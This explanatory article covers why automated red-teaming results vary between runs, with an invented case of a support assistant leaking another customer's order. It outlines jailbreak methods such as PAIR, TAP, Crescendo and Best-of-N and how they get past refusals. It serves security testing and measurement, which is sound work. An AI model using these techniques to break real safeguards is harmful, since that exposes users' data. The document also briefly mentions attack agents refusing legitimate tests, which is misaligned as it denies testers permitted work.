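# Reproducibility of randomly sampled and adaptive attacks in AI security testing

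## What an automated attack tool produces, and four meanings of "reproducible"

Automated attack tools test AI products by sending them messages meant to provoke forbidden behaviour, such as leaking private data, and recording which messages worked. Security teams call this automated red teaming, and often call the tools scanners. The results can be hard to repeat. A language model may answer the same message differently on a second try, and in many of these tools one language model also writes the attacks while another scores the answers. An attack that worked on Monday may fail on Tuesday even though nobody changed the product. Whether Monday's result still counts as reproducible depends on which of at least four meanings of the word the tester is using.

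### The parts of a test run

*Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (Brokman, Hofman and colleagues, 2024) examined four open-source tools, garak, Giskard, Microsoft's PyRIT and Meta's CyberSecEval. It found that in all of them an attacker supplies prompts, the product replies, and an evaluator decides whether the attack worked.

In an invented example, a shop runs a support assistant, a language model that can look up orders but must never show one customer another customer's order. The tester creates two fake accounts, places an order for garden chairs in the second, and signs in to the first. The goal, which is the forbidden behaviour the attack tries to cause, is a reply that reveals the chair order. The target is the whole assistant that customers use, including the model, the shop's standing instructions (its system prompt), its filters, its lookup tool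 and its data. A second language model, the attacker model, writes the messages. A third, the judge, compares each reply with the planted order and returns a verdict of 1 if the reply discloses any of it and 0 if not.

The first message asks for the order directly, and the assistant refuses. The attacker model receives the refusal and the judge's score of 0, then tries a different approach. After two more refusals, the fourth reply is friendlier and offers general help with delivery problems. The fifth message accepts that offer, and the assistant gives the delivery address for the chairs. The judge returns 1 and the loop stops. The tester now has a transcript of every message, reply, lookup, setting and verdict, and one finding, meaning a recorded attack that the judge scored as successful at least once.

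PyRIT runs the same loop under other names. In Microsoft's *Multi-Turn Attacks*, an "adversarial target" writes each prompt in response to the "objective target", and the loop continues until a scorer detects success or the attack reaches a turn limit. With a limit of four messages, the test of the shop's assistant would have counted as a failure. The scorer can be a fixed rule, a trained classifier or a language model, according to *PyRIT* (2024), the paper that introduced the tool.

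garak's *Reporting* describes three files that the tool writes after a run: a full log, a "hit log" of the successful attempts, and a summary of scores. Such a tool therefore produces both findings and rates, which people use differently. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes red teaming as an "existence proof", where the goal is a single example of bad behaviour, from red teaming as measurement, where the number has to be valid.

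### Temperature, random seed and attack success rate

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model gives every possible next token i a score z_i, and the token's probability is proportional to exp(z_i / T), where T is the temperature. Suppose that after the fifth message a token that opens a refusal scores 2, a token that opens a helpful answer scores 1, and every other token has a negligible probability. The assistant then begins a refusal 73% of the time at temperature 1, 88% at 0.5, and 62% at 2. At temperature 0, by convention, the program always picks the highest-scoring token (greedy decoding), so this assistant would refuse every time.

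A test at temperature 0 can therefore mislead about a product that runs at temperature 1. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) point out in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that a model that looks safe under greedy decoding may still produce harmful text a significant fraction of the time under ordinary sampling, and that an attack that works under greedy decoding may not work under ordinary sampling.

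The draws come from a random number generator, which produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, called the random seed. The garak command line accepts a seed and the number of replies to request for each prompt. But a seed affects only the programs that receive it, so an assistant on another company's servers still draws its own numbers unless its interface also accepts a seed.

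The attack success rate is the usual summary of a run. Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *When Scanners Lie*, write it as

ASR = (1/N) × Σ E(x_i, M(x_i))

where x_i is the i-th attack prompt, M(x_i) is the target's reply, and E is the judge's 1 or 0. The judge is part of the formula, so a different judge can turn the same replies into a different rate.

The result also depends on what N counts. The attack on the shop's assistant took five messages and one of them worked, so the success rate is 20% if N counts messages and 100% if it counts goals. Tools and papers report both kinds of figure. The main rate in garak pools all replies, but the tool also reports "hit@k", the chance that at least one of k replies to a prompt is a breach, averaged over prompts. The example in its documentation scores 0.2 at k = 1 and 1.0 at k = 5. The documentation's reasoning is that a jailbreak (a prompt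 that gets round a model's refusals) works even if it succeeds on only one reply in five. *PersonaTeaming* (2026) likewise reports both successes per attempted attack and the share of iterations with at least one success. An "attack success rate of 40%" means little without the unit and the number of tries.

### Three ways of producing attacks

The simplest source of attacks is a fixed list. The tester keeps, say, two hundred messages about other people's orders and sends all of them on every run. A language model may have helped write the list beforehand, as Brokman and colleagues note, but no model writes attacks during the test. The list can also hold whole conversations, whose messages the tool sends in order regardless of the target's replies. If the target is unchanged, only its replies and the verdicts can differ between runs. But Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024) concede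 in *garak* that a set plan can make an audit brittle and covers only a limited part of what a user might type.

Random sampling draws variants of a message instead. In garak, components called "buffs" paraphrase a prompt, encode it, or translate it into another language and back. Derczynski and colleagues compare them to fuzzing, the practice of feeding software altered inputs until it fails. The sampling doesn't depend on the target's earlier answers, so a tester who controls the program that generates the variants can regenerate them from a saved seed.

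An attack tool can succeed without varying its prompts, and some of what looks like a clever attack is just repeated sampling. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each of 160 plain requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times at temperature 2.0, and 83% of the requests got at least one reply that counted as a success. In an earlier comparison, which used a somewhat different judge, the best purpose-built jailbreak reached 88% on the same model.

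In an adaptive loop, like the one that attacked the shop's assistant, each message depends on the replies before it, so variation in the target's replies leads to variation in the attack. If the assistant had worded its fourth reply differently, the attacker model would probably have written a different fifth message, and fixing a seed on the tester's side could not have prevented that.

Some findings from adaptive tools don't depend on adaptation. *AgentRedBench* (2026) covers attacks on eight models working as agents in business software, over 215 scenarios with up to five attempts each. Of 1,017 successful attacks, 64.8% worked on the first attempt, when the attacker had no earlier failure to learn from. In a separate comparison with static attacks, the gain from adapting was 8.3 percentage points. The number of replies a finding was built on is therefore a better guide to how fragile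 it is than the name of the tool.

### Four claims

Computer science has tried to settle the vocabulary, with limited success. ACM, a large association of computing researchers, gives badges to papers whose results others have checked. Its *Artifact Review and Badging* separates repeatability (researchers can repeat their own computation), reproducibility (an independent group gets the same result with the authors' code and data) and replicability (an independent group gets it with its own materials). ACM used the last two words the other way round until 2020, when *New Changes to Badging Terminology* announced that it was swapping them to match other sciences.

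These distinctions turn on who repeats the work and with whose materials. For attack tools the harder question is what has to come out the same. *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility* (2020), in its analysis of ACM's definition, already allows for an outcome that is "different, although similar". One way to cope, which *Reproducibility, Replicability, and Repeatability* (2024) takes from earlier work by Goodman and colleagues, is to keep the one word and always add which kind is meant. For automated attacks there are four kinds:

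1. The whole run repeats token for token, with the same messages, replies and verdicts.
2. The recorded attack succeeds again when the tester sends it to the target again.
3. A fresh run of the attacker gives about the same success rate.
4. A fresh run finds the same weakness, possibly through quite different messages.

Claim 1 requires control over every random choice and every setting in the attacker, the target and the judge. Testers of hosted products rarely have that control. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, Erdem (2026) ran four language models as attackers, 100 times each, against one deliberately vulnerable server. Every run was meant to use a temperature of 0.3, but a later code audit showed that the calls to Claude had not set a temperature and had run at the provider's default of 1.0. Erdem also cites Anthropic's documentation, which warns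 that replies are not fully deterministic even at temperature 0.

Claim 1 can hold even for an attack that rarely succeeds. If the tester fixes the target's random seed, an attack that normally works once in a hundred tries can succeed on every repeat, because every repeat is the same draw.

Claim 4 needs a definition of "the same weakness". A workable one is the fault that a repair would remove. In the shop, that might be a lookup tool that returns any order without checking who is asking. The judge only registers that an address leaked, so somebody has to trace the leak through the recorded tool calls to find the fault. The number of distinct attacks does not show how many weaknesses there are. In the Erdem study, GPT-4o-mini followed 98 different strategies in 100 runs and fully succeeded in 56 of those runs. The server had one planted weakness in each of three services, so the 56 successful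 runs reached the same three weaknesses by paths that hardly ever repeated.

Claims 2, 3 and 4 can each fail while the other two hold. Suppose the tester runs the loop in twenty conversations on Monday and twenty on Tuesday. Within each day, the tool reuses whatever worked in earlier conversations. The tester also replays Monday's recorded attack ten times on Tuesday. Nobody changes the assistant. Besides the lookup tool, the assistant has a second fault, a returns form that prints the address for any parcel number. The figures below are invented.

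| Replays that succeed on Tuesday | Fresh conversations that succeed, Monday and Tuesday | Where the leaks come from | Claim that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 10 and 11 of 20 | Lookup tool on both days | 2 |
| 9 of 10 | 10 and 2 of 20 | Lookup tool on both days | 3 |
| 9 of 10 | 10 and 11 of 20 | Lookup tool on Monday, returns form on Tuesday | 4 |

In the first row, the recorded fifth message accepts an offer that the assistant made on Monday and does not make again, so the message no longer fits the conversation. The attacker model still reaches the lookup tool by writing new messages. In the second row, the attacker model happens to find the right approach early on Monday but only near the end on Tuesday. In the third, an early success with the returns form determines what the attacker model tries for the rest of Tuesday. A tester who looked only at the rate would report that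 nothing had changed and miss that the assistant has two faults.

### Who needs which claim

A developer fixing the leak needs claim 2 first, because if the attack seldom worked before the repair, its failure afterward is weak evidence that the repair worked. The developer needs claim 4 next, because a filter that blocks the wording of the fifth message leaves the lookup tool open to other wordings. A transcript that no longer replays is still somewhat useful to the developer, since its tool calls show which lookup returned the wrong customer's data.

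A release manager who compares two versions of the assistant needs claim 3. If an unchanged version scores 10 of 20 one day and 2 of 20 the next, the same drop after an update is no evidence of improvement. Running more attacks within each run does not solve this problem. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) reports three runs of one set-up, each with 36,864 attacks, and success rates of 33.5%, 17.3% and 25.2%. If that many attacks were independent, chance differences between individual attacks would change the rate by well under a percentage point, so nearly all of the spread comes from differences between the runs. Each run trained its own attacker and its own defender, which probably makes the spread wider than a tester with a fixed attacker model would see.

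An auditor who checks someone else's report usually asks for claim 2, with a threshold. When OpenAI (2026) opened a bounty programme for safety faults, it required that certain hijackings of its agents through third-party text be "reproducible at least 50% of the time". This is a sensible form of claim 2 for a system whose behaviour varies, though the announcement does not specify how many tries the check should use. The threshold also excludes an attack that works one time in five, which is a working attack by garak's reasoning.

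Researchers who compare attack methods need claim 3 for each method, with successes counted the same way. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a published comparison on Llama 2 13B Chat in which one method scored 0.89 and another 0.31. The first method had 392 tries per goal (eight replies under each of 49 sampling settings) and needed only one success, while the second got a single reply to its final prompt. If one try succeeds with probability p, at least one of K independent tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K, so a prompt that works 1% of the time passes a 392-try test about 98% of the time. Even if a second run reproduced both scores, the comparison would not show which method is better.

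## Why the same prompt gets different replies

An attack prompt may work only 1% of the time, whereas ordinary software usually returns the same output for the same input. Some of the variation is deliberate, because the program that runs the model picks words at random. Some comes from rounding in the model's calculations and persists at temperature 0. The rest comes from the product around the model, which can send the model different text at different times even when the user types the same message.

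### Random draws

At any temperature above 0, the program draws every token at random, and a reply takes hundreds of draws. If the most likely token has a probability of 99% at every step, the chance that a 200-token reply contains only most-likely tokens is 0.99^200, or about 13%. Most of the resulting differences don't matter to a tester, such as "sorry" instead of "apologies", but some turn a refusal into an answer.

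In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) measured how often that happens by sending 876 harmful requests from a public dataset, BeaverTails, to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model received each request 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures, for a total of 70,080 replies. A judge model labelled every reply as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received more than one label across the 20 replies. The table gives that share when only the seed changed.

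| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 20.1% | 18.6% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% |

These figures depend partly on the labels. Across all 20 replies, the average flip rate was 24.9% when Larsen used three labels, 17.8% when partial answers counted as compliance, and 11.4% when they counted as refusals. For two of the models, two judges labelled the replies, and keeping only those they agreed on cut the flip rate from 26.8% to 17.5%. Disagreement over labels therefore explains at most about a third of the flips.

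The flips also cluster in certain topics. For 89% of the copyright requests, fewer than 16 of the 20 replies shared a label, while replies to requests about self-harm hardly varied. All of these were plain requests, and Larsen notes that purpose-built jailbreaks and larger models may behave differently.

Larsen recommends at least three replies per prompt, because a single reply matches the majority label 92.4% of the time and three replies match it 95%. Three is too few for attack testing, because an attack that works on 2 replies out of 20 has "refusal" as its majority label, and three tries would miss it 73% of the time.

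In the temperature 0 row, 5% to 12% of requests still flipped, even though greedy decoding makes no random draws and the seed should have no effect. Llama's replies matched exactly across seeds 73.4% of the time, compared with 17.6% for Qwen 2.5. Where Llama's replies were identical, the judge's label changed in 0.2% of cases, so the judge was not the cause. Larsen suspected the arithmetic but did not test it.

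### Rounding and batch size

Computers store the numbers inside a language model with a limited number of digits and round after each step. With three significant digits, 1004 becomes 1000 and 1008 becomes 1010, so the order of the additions changes the total:

```
(1000 + 4) + 4  =  1000 + 4  =  1000
1000 + (4 + 4)  =  1000 + 8  =  1010
```

The model computes each token's score from many long sums, so adding the numbers in a different order gives slightly different scores. Usually this has no visible effect. But if the first token of a refusal scores 5.001 and the first token of a helpful answer scores 5.000, an error of 0.002 can reverse their order, and at temperature 0 the model always picks the token with the higher score. Every later token depends on the earlier ones, so the two replies diverge from that point.

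The common explanation for the changing order was timing. A graphics processor (GPU) has many cores that work in parallel. If each core adds its part to a shared total as soon as it finishes, the order depends on which core finishes first. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, argued that timing is not what makes language models vary. In a short post about that article, under the same title, Willison (2025) wrote that he, like many others, had believed the timing explanation.

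The Lab ran the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got the same result to the last bit every time. The GPU's cores were working in parallel, so parallel work alone does not cause variation. The software that generates text normally combines the cores' results in a fixed order and rarely needs to add them in the order they finish.

The Lab attributes the different replies to changes in batch size. A server groups requests from several users into a batch and processes them together. The batch size depends on how busy the server is. In a large batch, each core has enough work computing whole sums. In a small batch, some cores would sit idle, so the software splits each long sum among several cores and then adds up the parts. This changes the order of the additions, which changes the rounding. An identical batch would give an identical result, but a user cannot see or control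 what other people are sending.

The same effect can appear on a private server. If a tester runs fifty attack conversations in parallel on Monday and one on Tuesday, the batch size changes even though every setting is the same.

The best evidence for this account is an experiment in which the Lab removed the suspected cause. It gave Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different replies. The replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The Lab then switched to software that adds in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 replies were identical. If timing had contributed in this set-up, some variation should have remained.

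### Batch-invariant computation

Software is batch-invariant if it adds numbers in the same order for every batch size. Making a typical model batch-invariant means changing three operations that contain long sums: normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention, which relates each token to the earlier ones. Attention is the hardest to change because its sums grow with the conversation. Ordinary software splits a sum into more or fewer parts depending on how many cores are free. Thinking Machines Lab fixed the size of the parts instead, so a sum over 1,000 items always splits into three parts of 256 and one of 232.

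Batch-invariant software is slower. In the Lab's test on a smaller model, 1,000 short replies took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds after some tuning. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported a smaller average slowdown of 34% for SGLang, an open-source program for serving models. LMSYS also ran several tests of 50 trials each with varying batches. The ordinary mode produced as many as 18 different outputs in a single test, while the deterministic mode produced only one per test.

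SGLang can also make replies repeat above temperature 0, because it accepts a seed with each request. It adds noise derived from the seed to every token's score and picks the token with the highest total. The noise follows the Gumbel distribution, which leaves each token with its normal chance of being picked. At launch, the mode did not support mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, and it was not deterministic for models spread over more than two GPUs.

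vLLM, another widely used open-source server, has a similar mode that a tester switches on with one environment variable. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* still described it as a beta feature in November 2026, but listed support for many NVIDIA, AMD and Intel processors and successful tests on large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and gpt-oss-120b. Support depends on the installed version, since an earlier edition of vLLM's *Batch Invariance* required NVIDIA's H-series or B-series GPUs.

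Testers should check the mode on their own machines before relying on it. *Batch-invariance* (Yang, In and Zhang, 2025) tested the first version of vLLM's code on several small models and found that none was batch-invariant. *Investigating Flaky `test_eagle_dp`* (monishver11) described one of vLLM's own tests that, with the mode on, failed intermittently on one type of GPU but passed on other hardware. A simple check is to send one prompt a few hundred times at temperature 0, alone and mixed with other traffic, and count the distinct replies. The prompt should call for a long reply, because the replies in the Feynman experiment were identical for the first 100 tokens.

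### The product around the model

Even a deterministic model can give a different reply when its input changes, and the user's message is only part of the input. In the invented shop, the assistant also reads the system prompt, the date, retrieved help articles, and whatever the lookup tool returns. On Monday the tool reports that the garden chairs are on their way. By Tuesday they have arrived, so the assistant no longer makes the offer that the recorded attack relies on. If the assistant keeps notes about customers, Tuesday's input may also include a note from Monday's attack that this customer keeps asking about other people's orders.

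Agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools, add more of this hidden state. Anthropic's *Create a Message*, the reference page for requests to its Claude models, lists a memory tool, conversations that Anthropic's server stores between requests, and a code tool whose variables can survive from one request to the next. A developer can also load add-on instructions, called skills, and set their version to "latest", so a new version takes effect without any change to the request.

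Filters and routing can change which system answers. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have the same capabilities, but only Fable 5 includes classifiers that refuse some requests. When an attack on Fable 5 fails, a classifier may have stopped it rather than the model itself.

Developers using the newer Claude Fable 5.2 can have requests it declines rerouted to Claude Opus 4.8 or Claude Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*. A tester who doesn't record which model replied could attribute another model's answer to Fable 5.2.

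Companies also change the service behind a model without changing the model's name. On November 3, 2026, Anthropic's *Release notes* listed a text watermark for Claude Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which were already in use. Text watermarks usually favour some tokens over others. If this one does, it changed the odds of each reply to the same prompt.

Intermediaries also make such changes. OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many companies' models, ignored one setting for how much a Claude model should reason until June 2026, when it began passing the setting on. A test script that had always included the setting would have started testing a differently configured model that day. Both companies published notes on these changes, but testers who didn't read them could have missed the changes.

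### Seeds, fingerprints and model versions

Fixing the seed and setting the temperature to 0, once the obvious controls for a model hosted on someone else's servers, never guaranteed identical replies. Some recent models don't support either setting.

OpenAI promised only "(mostly) consistent outputs" in its 2023 guide, *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter*. It introduced the seed together with a "system fingerprint", a code in each reply that identifies the server configuration. Replies may change when the fingerprint does, but also when it doesn't, because batch sizes can vary under the same configuration. The feature began as a beta for two models, and OpenAI has since archived the guide.

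Microsoft's *Reproducible output*, which covers OpenAI models on the Azure service, describes the seed as a best-effort feature that doesn't guarantee identical replies. It adds that requests allowing longer replies are generally less repeatable. This is expected under the rounding explanation, because a longer reply has more places where two tokens nearly tie.

OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for an older interface, now recommends a newer one, Responses, for new projects. In a 2025 thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Seed parameter use in 4.1 (and reasoning models too?)*, a user answered that the seed works only in the older interface. If that is still true, a tester who follows OpenAI's recommendation cannot use the seed.

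Anthropic's interface doesn't let developers set a seed. Until 2026 it accepted a temperature for every model, though Anthropic warned that replies would not be fully deterministic even at 0. Anthropic then announced that Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 return an error if a request uses a non-default value for temperature, or for top_k or top_p, which restrict the draw to the most likely tokens. For Fable 5.2, Anthropic tells developers to omit all three settings. Developers can still choose an effort level, which controls how deeply the model reasons, but the amount of reasoning varies between requests at any level.

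These changes can corrupt a test without anyone noticing. The code editor Cursor stopped working with Opus 4.7 on Amazon's cloud because Cursor still sent a temperature setting, as its staff confirmed in the forum thread *Opus 4.7 not functioning on Bedrock because of Temperature deprecation / 400*. An attack tool with the same fault might count every error message as a failed attack and report that the product is very safe. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* lists the temperature as "ignored" for Claude Sonnet 5, so a request that includes one succeeds on OpenRouter. If the tool set the temperature to 0, its log would then show 0 even though the model ran at its default.

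Version names are more useful, because they at least stop a tester from comparing two different models by accident. Earlier Claude names included a date, such as claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929, but the newer claude-fable-5-2 does not. Neither kind of name covers the filters, watermarks and server software around the model. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* defines a "legacy" model as one that will no longer receive updates, which suggests that an active model may still receive them.

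A recorded attack may also become impossible to rerun because the model it worked on has been retired. Requests to a retired Claude model fail. In the October 2025 version of *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promised at least 60 days' notice before a retirement. In *Claude Opus 4.7*, AWS gives that model's launch date on Amazon's cloud as April 16, 2026, and promises to keep it for at least a year.

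### Temperature 0 on a commercial service

Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) tested how repeatable replies are at temperature 0 on models that still accept that setting. In an appendix to a paper about how consistently jailbreaks succeed, they sent 20 harmless prompts to Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, ten times each. The prompts covered facts, arithmetic, code, creative writing and reasoning. The exact-match rate was 98.5% for Haiku 4.5 and 58.5% for Sonnet 4.6.

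Many of the prompts have very short answers, such as the capital of France, so the rates would probably be lower for replies as long as those in a typical attack conversation. Batch size is the most likely cause of the varying replies, but an outsider can't rule out differences in hardware or a change to the service between runs. The test included no jailbreak prompts because they would have breached the provider's terms, so it doesn't show how often a model would refuse a prompt in one run and comply in another. In Larsen's experiment, far more replies changed their wording at temperature 0 than changed their label, and the same is probably true here.

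### What a tester can fix

The answer depends mostly on who runs the model.

| Source of variation | Model on the tester's own servers | Remote product |
|---|---|---|
| Random draws | Send a recorded seed with every request | Usually no control, so repeat each attack many times |
| Rounding | Use batch-invariant software, and keep the same software version and type of GPU | No control |
| Model | Keep a copy of the model file | Request the most specific version name and note its retirement date |
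| Amount of reasoning | Set it explicitly | Set it explicitly where the interface allows |
| Data, tools and memory | Restore a saved copy and reset the clock before every run | Use a new test account with the same planted data |
| Filters and substitute models | Run a fixed version of each filter | Record which model replied and whether a filter refused |

The right-hand column applies to testers who can send requests directly to the model's interface. Someone who tests the shop's assistant through its chat window can only create new accounts and repeat the attack.

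On a self-hosted model, a fixed list of, say, fifty seeds is better than a single fixed seed, which only repeats one draw. Testers can reproduce all fifty replies exactly and use them to estimate how often the attack works.

Freezing the tools needs more care. A tester can restore the database to a saved state before each run, which removes the variation and keeps the real tool in the test. Replacing the shop's lookup tool with a script that always returns the same record would also make runs easier to compare, but the fault in the shop is that the real tool never checks who is asking. A test using the script would keep reporting a leak after the developers had repaired the tool.

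Testers also need to take care when replaying stored conversations on remote products. Fable 5.2 returns its reasoning in blocks that the developer's program sends back on the next turn. According to Anthropic, if a tester replays a conversation through an unrelated account, the service drops those blocks but the request still succeeds, so the model continues without its earlier reasoning. If the tester edits an earlier message and sends the blocks back, the request fails by default.

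A tester can't stop a remote product from changing, but can sometimes detect changes by sending a fixed set of harmless prompts alongside every attack run. It works best to send each prompt many times and compare a simple property, such as how often the assistant calls the lookup tool. Comparing the exact text would raise constant false alarms, because a model like Sonnet 4.6 often words its reply differently even when nothing has changed. When the tester wants to compare two versions of a product and both are still available, alternating between them within the same hour exposes both to roughly the same server load and unannounced changes.

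## Why a second run of the attacker finds different attacks

Even if a tester freezes the target's data, memory and model version, a second run will rarely produce the same attacks. Attack tools make random choices of their own, and an adaptive tool bases each message on the replies before it, so a small difference early in a run affects every later message. Two runs can have almost the same success rate but find different attacks.

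### Where chance enters four methods

How much the randomness matters depends on the attack method. The well-known methods Best-of-N, PAIR, TAP and Crescendo use it in different ways. Open-source tools such as PyRIT, garak and Promptfoo include TAP and Crescendo, according to Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested*.

Best-of-N sends the target one randomly altered copy of a request after another until the judge reports a success or the tries run out. The alterations don't depend on earlier replies. Both the alterations and the target's replies are randomly sampled, and a saved seed on the tester's side reproduces only the alterations.

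The randomness in the target's replies seems to matter a great deal. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), which introduced the method, reports that successful attacks on audio models did not work consistently when resent at temperature 1. For many, the most likely reply was harmless. The researchers also tested the first 480 alterations from their search on every request with two Gemini models, and no alteration worked on more than five requests. This suggests that there is rarely one special alteration for a second run to rediscover.

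Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR) uses an attacker model to revise a single prompt. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual loop of prompt, reply and score, except that the target answers each prompt in a fresh conversation. By default, PAIR runs 30 of these loops, called streams, for each goal, and each stream tries up to three prompts.

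The attacker model runs at temperature 1 because the search needs its 30 streams to differ, but this randomness also makes the search hard to repeat. Chao and colleagues wrote only three sets of instructions for the attacker, so at temperature 0 the streams would start from about three different prompts.

TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning) extends PAIR. *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) tested a set-up in which the attacker model writes four revisions of every surviving prompt in each round. An evaluator model deletes the revisions that have drifted off the goal, and the tool sends the rest to the target. The evaluator then scores each reply from 1 to 10. A 10 counts as a success and ends the search. Otherwise the ten highest-scoring prompts survive, and the search continues for up to ten rounds.

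The evaluator therefore affects which attacks the tool finds as well as how it counts them. The tool keeps the ten highest-scoring of up to 40 new prompts, but whole-number scores produce many ties, which the program breaks arbitrarily. Which prompts it keeps affects the success rate. When Mehrotra and colleagues switched off the check for off-topic prompts, the success rate against GPT-4 Turbo fell from 84% to 72%, even though the tool sent more than twice as many prompts. They attribute this to off-topic prompts, which can fill all ten places and push out every useful one.

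Crescendo is a multi-turn attack that opens with a harmless general question related to the goal. Each later message refers to the target's last reply and asks for slightly more. According to *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024), this exploits a model's tendency to follow patterns and to pay attention to recent text, especially text it wrote itself. If the target refuses, the attacker edits the question and resends it. An automated version uses an attacker model to write the questions.

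PAIR and TAP send each prompt without the earlier ones, so the prompt that finally works is self-contained. The last message of a Crescendo attack may make no sense without the replies before it, which are themselves randomly sampled.

Some newer tools add another source of variation because they might use different attack methods from one run to the next. Help Net Security describes AI agents that choose the methods after a tester states a goal in plain language. One such agent, from the security firm Dreadnode, ran 674 attacks on Meta's Llama Scout in about three hours. The model behind an agent may also refuse to set up a legitimate test because the tester's goal appears harmful.

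### How one changed reply changes the rest

A process is path-dependent if early events determine which later events are possible. In the invented shop, Monday's attack built on the assistant's offer of help with deliveries. Suppose that on Tuesday the attacker model sends the same first four messages, but the assistant happens to offer help with returns instead. The attacker model then sends a fifth message about returns and gets the address from the faulty returns form. Both runs succeed after five messages, but they expose different faults.

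It is hard to build a fixed test set of multi-turn attack conversations because each turn depends on the model's previous reply, as Russinovich and colleagues point out. They propose running their automated tool against each model instead.

In TAP, a reply's score alone can change the course of a run. If a prompt scores 3 instead of 4, it may not be among the ten prompts TAP keeps, and TAP then never generates the later prompts that would have descended from it.

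PAIR is less path-dependent than its design suggests, because each stream has only three prompts and so no prompt depends on more than two replies. When Chao and colleagues tested streams of up to twelve prompts, successes were most likely on the first or second prompt. Streams of more than 50 prompts did worse because the attacker model kept repeating itself. Most of the difference between two PAIR runs therefore probably comes from the 30 fresh starts.

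### What a fixed seed controls

A seed fixes the random numbers used to select the attacker model's words, but the selection also depends on the model's input, which includes the target's replies. Suppose the next random number is 0.70 and the attacker model has two candidate words. After the target's reply on Monday, the first word has a probability of 0.72, so any number below 0.72 selects it. On Tuesday, a different reply lowers that probability to 0.68, and the same 0.70 selects the second word. The rest of the message will probably differ too, and the target then responds to a different message.

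The attacker model can also get different random numbers in a second run. Each token uses one random number, so if the model takes all its numbers from a single sequence, one extra token shifts the numbers for every later message. Using a separate seed for each message prevents this shift, but a changed reply can still change the probabilities.

The first difference between runs can come from a remote target at any time, through its own random draws, its batch sizes or a change in its data. Chao and colleagues ran their targets at temperature 0 and gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a fixed seed "to ensure reproducibility". But OpenAI promised only mostly consistent replies under a seed, so the seed could reduce the variation but not rule it out.

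Mehrotra and colleagues later ran PAIR for comparison, using its default attacker model and evaluator, and got different success rates from those in the original paper. Chance may not be the only reason, since two teams rarely match every setting.

If the target runs on the tester's own machine, a fixed seed can make two searches identical when they should be independent. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) compared safeguards around a model by attacking each one separately. In an earlier version of the study, the searches shared a stream of random numbers. Whenever two safeguards blocked nothing and left the search's scores unchanged, the program ran the same search twice. Any differences between the two sets of results came only from the judge, so the safeguards appeared to fail on the same goals. Alotaibi and Ahmed fixed this by giving every search its own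 seed.

### The first success ends the search

Best-of-N, PAIR and TAP all stop at the first prompt that the judge scores as a success. That prompt becomes the finding, even if it succeeded by luck and hundreds of others would have worked just as well.

Two runs can record different attacks even if they send the same prompts in the same order, because a prompt that works in one run may fail in the other. Suppose the list of prompts is long, each prompt works independently with probability p, and each run stops at its first success. Both runs stop at prompt number k with probability [p(1 − p)^(k−1)]², and adding this up over every k gives p / (2 − p). The two runs therefore record the same prompt only about 5% of the time if each prompt works 10% of the time, compared with about 82% if each works 90% of the time. A second run is much less likely to record the same attack when the attacks are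 weak.

If a tool runs 30 streams in parallel and stops them all at the first success, chance variation in server speed may also determine which stream produces the finding.

Early stopping also loses information. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) compares data from Best-of-N with data from a project that made 10,000 attempts at every problem. The Best-of-N researchers stopped at the first success, or after 10,000 attempts if none succeeded. The paper suggests this may be why two ways of estimating the same trend agreed less well on the Best-of-N data. If a tester's log ends with a success on the fortieth try, it gives only a rough idea of how often such prompts work, and the tool has sent the successful prompt only once. Making a fixed number of tries takes more attempts but gives a usable success rate.

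### How much two runs have in common

Alotaibi and Ahmed needed to know how consistently an attack repeats without a safeguard before they could tell whether two safeguards shared a weakness. They attacked Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023, with 100 harmful goals from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark. They repeated the whole attack three times with different seeds.

Their attacker is a genetic search, which improves a group of prompts by selection. It keeps 24 prompts at a time, each combining the forbidden request with some prewritten sentences from a pool of 30. It scores each prompt by how likely the target is to begin its reply by agreeing. For 30 generations, it keeps the best quarter and makes new prompts by recombining the sentences and changing some at random. The judge runs only after the search ends, so luck in early stopping does not affect the results. The search needs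 the target's token probabilities, which a remote product may not reveal.

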